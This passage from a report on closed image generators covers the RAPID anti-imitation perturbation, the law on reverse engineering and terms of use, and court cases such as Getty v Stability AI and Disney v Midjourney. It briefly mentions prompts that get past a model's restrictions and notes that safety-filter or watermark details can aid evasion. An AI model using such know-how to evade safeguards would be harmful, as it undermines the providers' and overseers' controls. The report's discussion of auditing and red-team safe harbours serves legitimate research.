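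$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_v\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}-\lambda_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}-\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{color}}$$

The first term keeps the pictures looking normal and has by far the largest weight. The second rewards changes that strongly alter the compressed array a student's encoder would produce, and the third rewards colour errors when a student's decoder turns that array back into a picture.

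In one test, the team trained a student on 500 pictures of faces from the open model PixArt. The student's quality score, out of 5, fell from 4.91 before training to 4.18 with ordinary pictures and 1.91 with protected ones, so even the ordinary pictures made it worse. A serious imitator would probably use far more pictures and train more carefully. RAPID might also work less well against a student with a very different encoder, such as Janus-Pro, which turns pictures into tokens from a fixed list.

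Because RAPID retrains the decoder, it might also defeat the re-encoding test for public autoencoders.

### Whether open research needs closed teachers

Researchers who publish datasets of closed generators' outputs argue that these generators hold back everyone who can't afford to build their own. With a public dataset, one team pays for the images and others can reuse them, check them and compare training methods. The dataset also preserves examples of a model's behaviour after the company has replaced it.

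Ye and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's pictures offer training material that real photographs, though plentiful, often lack. They point out that photographs rarely show a cube-shaped football or exactly eight red apples, and often contain background objects that the caption doesn't mention. GPT-4o can draw just the requested objects against a plain wall, which makes it easier for a student model to connect words with what they describe. Training on their dataset of about 180,000 GPT-4o pictures also improved other open models, including BLIP3-o.

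Open developers can also build a strong model without training on a closed generator's outputs. Alibaba's team trained Z-Image only on real pictures, using a classifier to remove AI-generated ones. In their tests, it matched or beat leading competitors in several respects. They estimate the computing cost at $628,000, much more than the $96 for Janus-4o, but Janus-4o's developers started with a model that someone else had already paid to train.

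The most direct comparison is in *ScaleEdit-12M* (March 2026). Chen, Cui and colleagues used only open models to make 12 million editing examples, because buying that many from a commercial service would cost too much. At Apple's 26 cents each, they would cost about $3.1 million. The team then fine-tuned the open model UniWorld-V1 on this dataset and separately on others, including some made with closed generators. The model scored 6.55 on GEdit with the new dataset, higher than with any of the others.

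The open models' pictures may not be as good individually. Guanzhou Chen and colleagues trained each model for one pass over its dataset, so the model with 12 million examples also got far more training than one with a few hundred thousand.

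## What the law allows and what courts accept as evidence

People who want to copy a closed image generator and people who want to audit it both send it thousands of prompts and study the pictures. Trade-secret law in the United States and the European Union generally permits this, but the providers' terms of use often forbid it. Studios, artists and photo agencies have also submitted generated pictures as evidence in lawsuits. Judges have accepted them as evidence of what a particular version of a model can draw, but facts about training data have come mostly from the providers.

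### Trade secrets

A generator's design can be a trade secret if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it private and it is valuable because rivals don't know it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy but expressly exclude reverse engineering. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, lets people observe, study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. So an investigator who works out from a service's pictures that it uses a public autoencoder has probably not misappropriated a trade secret.

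Collecting a very large number of outputs is riskier. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A provider might make the same argument about someone who collects a million pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the bot in effect copied part of an existing database, while a generator makes each picture on request.

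A contract can also take away the freedom to study a product. The EU directive protects only people who have no valid legal duty to limit what they learn, and terms of use may create such a duty. US law is less clear on whether an ordinary ban on reverse engineering counts as a duty of secrecy. Even if it doesn't, a customer who ignores the ban may have broken the contract.

### What the terms of use forbid

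The table summarises the 2025 versions of three providers' general consumer terms. Companies revise these terms often, so an auditor should save a dated copy before starting.

| Provider | Reverse engineering | Automated collection | Training other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, except where the law overrides the ban | Bans automated extraction of data or outputs | Bans using outputs to develop competing models |
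| Google | Bans it as a way to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, except where the law allows it | Bans automated access that ignores a site's machine-readable instructions | Bans using AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models |
| Midjourney | Banned for both the service and its pictures | Banned | Bans using the service for "competitive research" |

Midjourney's terms restrict auditors the most, because they leave almost no way to collect a large sample. A script that types prompts into the ChatGPT website appears to break OpenAI's consumer terms, but OpenAI's API is meant for automated requests and has its own terms.

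Courts can enforce such bans, as a US appeals court did in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003) when it upheld a software licence's ban on reverse engineering. The EU's Software Directive, by contrast, voids terms that stop a lawful user of a program from observing and testing how it works. But that right belongs to people entitled to use a copy of the program. Customers of a hosted generator receive only pictures, so the directive may not help them.

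A provider that sues an auditor would also have to show what it lost from the breach, which could be difficult if the auditor only published a finding. Closing the auditor's account is much easier. The terms bind only people who accept them, so a developer who downloads a public dataset of GPT-4o's pictures may never have agreed to OpenAI's ban on training competing models.

### Bypassing access controls

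In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other trustworthiness problems.

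The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. The Office accepted that the research mattered but was not persuaded that section 1201 was preventing it. Researchers' main problems were closed accounts, usage limits and terms of service, and an exemption would not have changed any of these. The Office also doubted that many common techniques, such as writing prompts to get past a model's restrictions, violate section 1201.

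The decision is therefore less damaging to auditors than it may sound. An auditor who only sends prompts and analyses the pictures probably doesn't need the exemption. Anyone who broke into a server to copy a decoder would face other laws too. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next round is due to take effect.

### Two different copyright claims

Copyright law treats training and output as separate acts. A developer who downloads a photograph for training copies it, which may infringe copyright even if the model never generates a similar image. US developers argue that such copying is fair use, which needs no permission.

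A generated picture may infringe copyright if it reproduces protected parts of a work, however the model learned them. If a model learned Darth Vader only from fan art, its pictures of him could still infringe Disney's rights in the character. The source of the model's knowledge therefore matters much less in a claim about outputs than in one about training. Conversely, a model trained on a painter's work may produce a picture in that painter's style without copying anything that copyright protects.

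### Getty's watermarks in the High Court

The most detailed examination of generated pictures as evidence is in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided in the High Court in London. Getty originally claimed that both the training of Stable Diffusion and the model's outputs infringed its copyright. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and the outputs claim after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. The judge still had to decide a trade mark claim about watermarks and a claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy".

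Stability admitted that it had trained on at least some of Getty's images, and that the English part of LAION contained about 12.3 million of them, so Getty didn't need the generated pictures to prove training. Getty used those pictures to prove that each version of Stable Diffusion had generated an image with a Getty or iStock watermark for at least one UK user.

The two sides' experts, Hany Farid for Getty and Thomas Brox for Stability, agreed that the marks appeared because the model had trained on pictures that contained them, probably many different ones.

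Farid and Getty's solicitors tested Stable Diffusion with real Getty captions, captions reworded by ChatGPT, new captions in Getty's style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". Versions 1.2 to 2.1 all produced watermarks. Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6 produced none in 2,600 attempts, although a separate set of experiments got one watermarked picture from XL and three from version 1.6.

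Both experts treated this as proof that watermarks could appear, but not as evidence of how often they did. The judge wanted evidence that people really used such prompts. Stability had supplied a random sample of 10,000 customer prompts, and only one matched a Getty caption for five words or more: "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. She therefore disregarded the prompts that copied or imitated captions. She accepted "news photo" because someone had already used it to make a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, and "vector art" because it also appeared in users' prompts.

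Pictures found online were often useless as evidence because nobody knew which model had made them. One had reached Getty with a message that mentioned Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney, so the judge refused to attribute it to Stability. Another supposedly came from Stable Diffusion XL but was more than a month older than that model's first public release. An attribution classifier might have helped with the first picture, but it would have had to tell neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion apart, which is where such classifiers make many of their mistakes.

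Stability ran its own experiment with 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts. It made 4,000 requests to each of four versions and got no watermarks. The judge gave this little weight, and a calculation supports her. If one picture in 10,000 had a watermark, a test of 4,000 independent pictures would find none about two times in three. Yet by Getty's figures, users of Stability's DreamStudio website had made 170 million pictures by October 2022. At one in 10,000, 17,000 of those would have had watermarks.

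Stability held much better evidence in the more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated, but its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty didn't pursue the pictures, and the judge later ruled that it couldn't complain about the gap in its evidence. If watermarks appeared in one picture in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 would almost certainly have included some.

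Getty won only narrowly. The judge found that real UK users had probably received Getty and iStock watermarks from versions 1.x, and Getty watermarks from versions 2.x. She found no such evidence for Stable Diffusion XL or version 1.6. Her findings of trade mark infringement rest on three example pictures, because the marks varied from clear lettering to an unreadable smear. She also declined to say how many Getty works Stability had used in training. Even a reliable count of the Getty works in the original dataset would not have shown how many remained after filtering.

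Getty lost the copyright claim. The judge held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce copyrighted works is not an infringing copy of them. A week later, a Munich court reached a different result in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. ChatGPT had repeated long passages of the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and these outputs persuaded the court that the model contained copies of them. The decisions don't directly conflict, because Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its works.

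In a follow-up ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge let Getty appeal on the copyright point. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its other copyright claims, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. The dismissal may not be final, because the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

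Getty is also suing in California, where it accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs for training. In April 2026, a judge allowed most of the case to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) puts the trial in January 2028.

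### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

The Hollywood studios use generated pictures more directly. Naraghi's *Major Studios Strike Back* describes how their complaint sets Midjourney's pictures beside the original characters. The comparison is meant to prove that the outputs themselves are infringing copies. The studios also claim that Midjourney infringed their copyright by copying their characters in training.

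Midjourney asked for every prompt the studios had tried, including those that produced nothing useful, to learn how hard they had worked to get the pictures in their complaint. In June 2026, a federal court refused to order this, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). The studios must disclose the prompts behind the pictures in the complaint, along with the other pictures generated at the same time. They can keep the unused prompts private because those would reveal how the lawyers prepared the case.

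A picture of Darth Vader that took 1,000 attempts copies the character as much as one that took a single attempt. But someone who sees only the successful picture can't tell how often ordinary customers get one like it. The court thought the unused prompts would make little difference to damages, because the case involves tens of millions of subscribers' prompts and the two sides were preparing to sample them statistically. That sample should be far better evidence of frequency than any lawyer's experiment, and Getty chose not to collect evidence of this kind.

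*Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* criticises the ruling for making it harder to test how well a company's safeguards work. But the court pointed out that Midjourney can search its own records for the studios' prompts. Any auditor who uses a closed service leaves a similar record. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the ruling also limited what the studios must disclose about their own use of AI, and that Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling in July.

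On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 and its video model. The question of what Midjourney trained on will therefore not depend on the pictures it generates. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the transfer includes captions and metadata. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out.

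With this data, the studios' experts can search for a particular film frame instead of inferring its presence from a near-copy. They could also check whether Midjourney trained on another generator's pictures, if Midjourney's records identify those pictures. But the data goes to the studios' outside lawyers and experts, so other researchers can't test their methods against it unless the court makes the results public.

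The court has not yet decided whether Midjourney infringed. In July, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that the company is liable for its users' infringement. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a service must actively encourage infringement to be liable. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading a Supreme Court decision from March, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-October.

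A related case suggests that close likenesses are enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss. In May 2026, another judge in the same district refused to dismiss the studios' lawsuit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the studios had made a plausible case based on the system's near-perfect likenesses of their characters. At this stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, so the ruling isn't a finding that MiniMax infringed.

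### Andersen v. Stability AI

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of visual artists is suing Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists claims ranging from copyright infringement to false endorsement, which means wrongly suggesting that an artist supports a product. The artists argue that the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains their works in a transformed form, and that distributing the model therefore distributes the works. They offered generated pictures and research on memorisation to support this argument.

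In August 2024, Judge William Orrick found both theories plausible and let them proceed without deciding whether they were correct. That depends on whether the artists' works exist inside the systems in some form, a question he left for a later stage.

Generated pictures can provide only limited support for this claim, because extraction experiments have recovered only a tiny share of training images. The artists may therefore need evidence from inside the models. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing is on 29 September 2027. The judge will then consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any issues without a trial.

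### What companies must disclose

New laws require developers to publish some of what outsiders have had to infer. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which include large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models released before that date. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for data collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by volume of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

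Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether they used synthetic data. A company in Adobe's position would have to reveal that it used synthetic data, but it might do so in a general statement that doesn't mention Midjourney.

Neither law requires a list of individual works. Suppose a photographer has 300 pictures on a small website. The site probably won't appear among the top domains, and the phrase "publicly available images" in a Californian summary wouldn't show whether the pictures were included. The photographer would still need a lawsuit, an admission or a near-copy to find out. The summaries are more useful for checking broad claims, such as a company's statement that it trained only on licensed pictures.

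The marking rules could replace more of the forensic analysis. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark generated images in a machine-readable form, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. The mark must show that the image is artificial, but it doesn't have to name the generator.

California's AI Transparency Act requires generators with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden mark in their pictures. As far as is technically feasible, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. The provider must also offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set the Act's start date as 2 August 2026. If a picture still has the mark, people can read its source from it instead of using a classifier to guess.

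That would have spared Getty much of its trouble with pictures of unknown origin. But many disputed pictures predate the law, come from smaller services or no longer carry their marks. None of these laws requires a company to disclose which autoencoder it uses, whether it has a diffusion head or how it rewrites prompts, so researchers will still have to infer these details from closed generators' outputs.

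### Secrecy and protection for auditors

Providers have good reasons to keep some things private. A detailed description of a model would help competitors copy expensive work. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in 2023 when it withheld the architecture and training data of its language model GPT-4. Details of a safety filter or a watermark can help people get around it. Companies also have a strong motive to withhold full lists of training images because the lists could expose them to lawsuits, though that is a poor justification for secrecy.

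Researchers respond that companies can use their terms to silence critics. Midjourney banned Reid Southen's account after he published examples of film frames it had reproduced. His tests did not bypass any security measures, and they revealed copying that matters to the films' owners. Independent researchers who fear a ban or a lawsuit may avoid such work, leaving it to companies with large legal budgets.

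In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies. A company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow responsible rules for disclosing problems. It would also stop closing their accounts, or at least give them an independent way to appeal. The second promise matters more for studies of outputs, because losing an account ends the work immediately, whether or not the company ever sues.

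It is hard to tell a researcher auditing a model from a company copying it. A provider could ask researchers to register their accounts and agree not to train models on the results. But a dishonest provider could then give registered researchers better service than ordinary customers. A law could avoid this by protecting unregistered tests as well, if the researcher keeps full records, collects no more pictures than the study needs and doesn't use them to build a competing product. Providers could still sue companies that copy their models.
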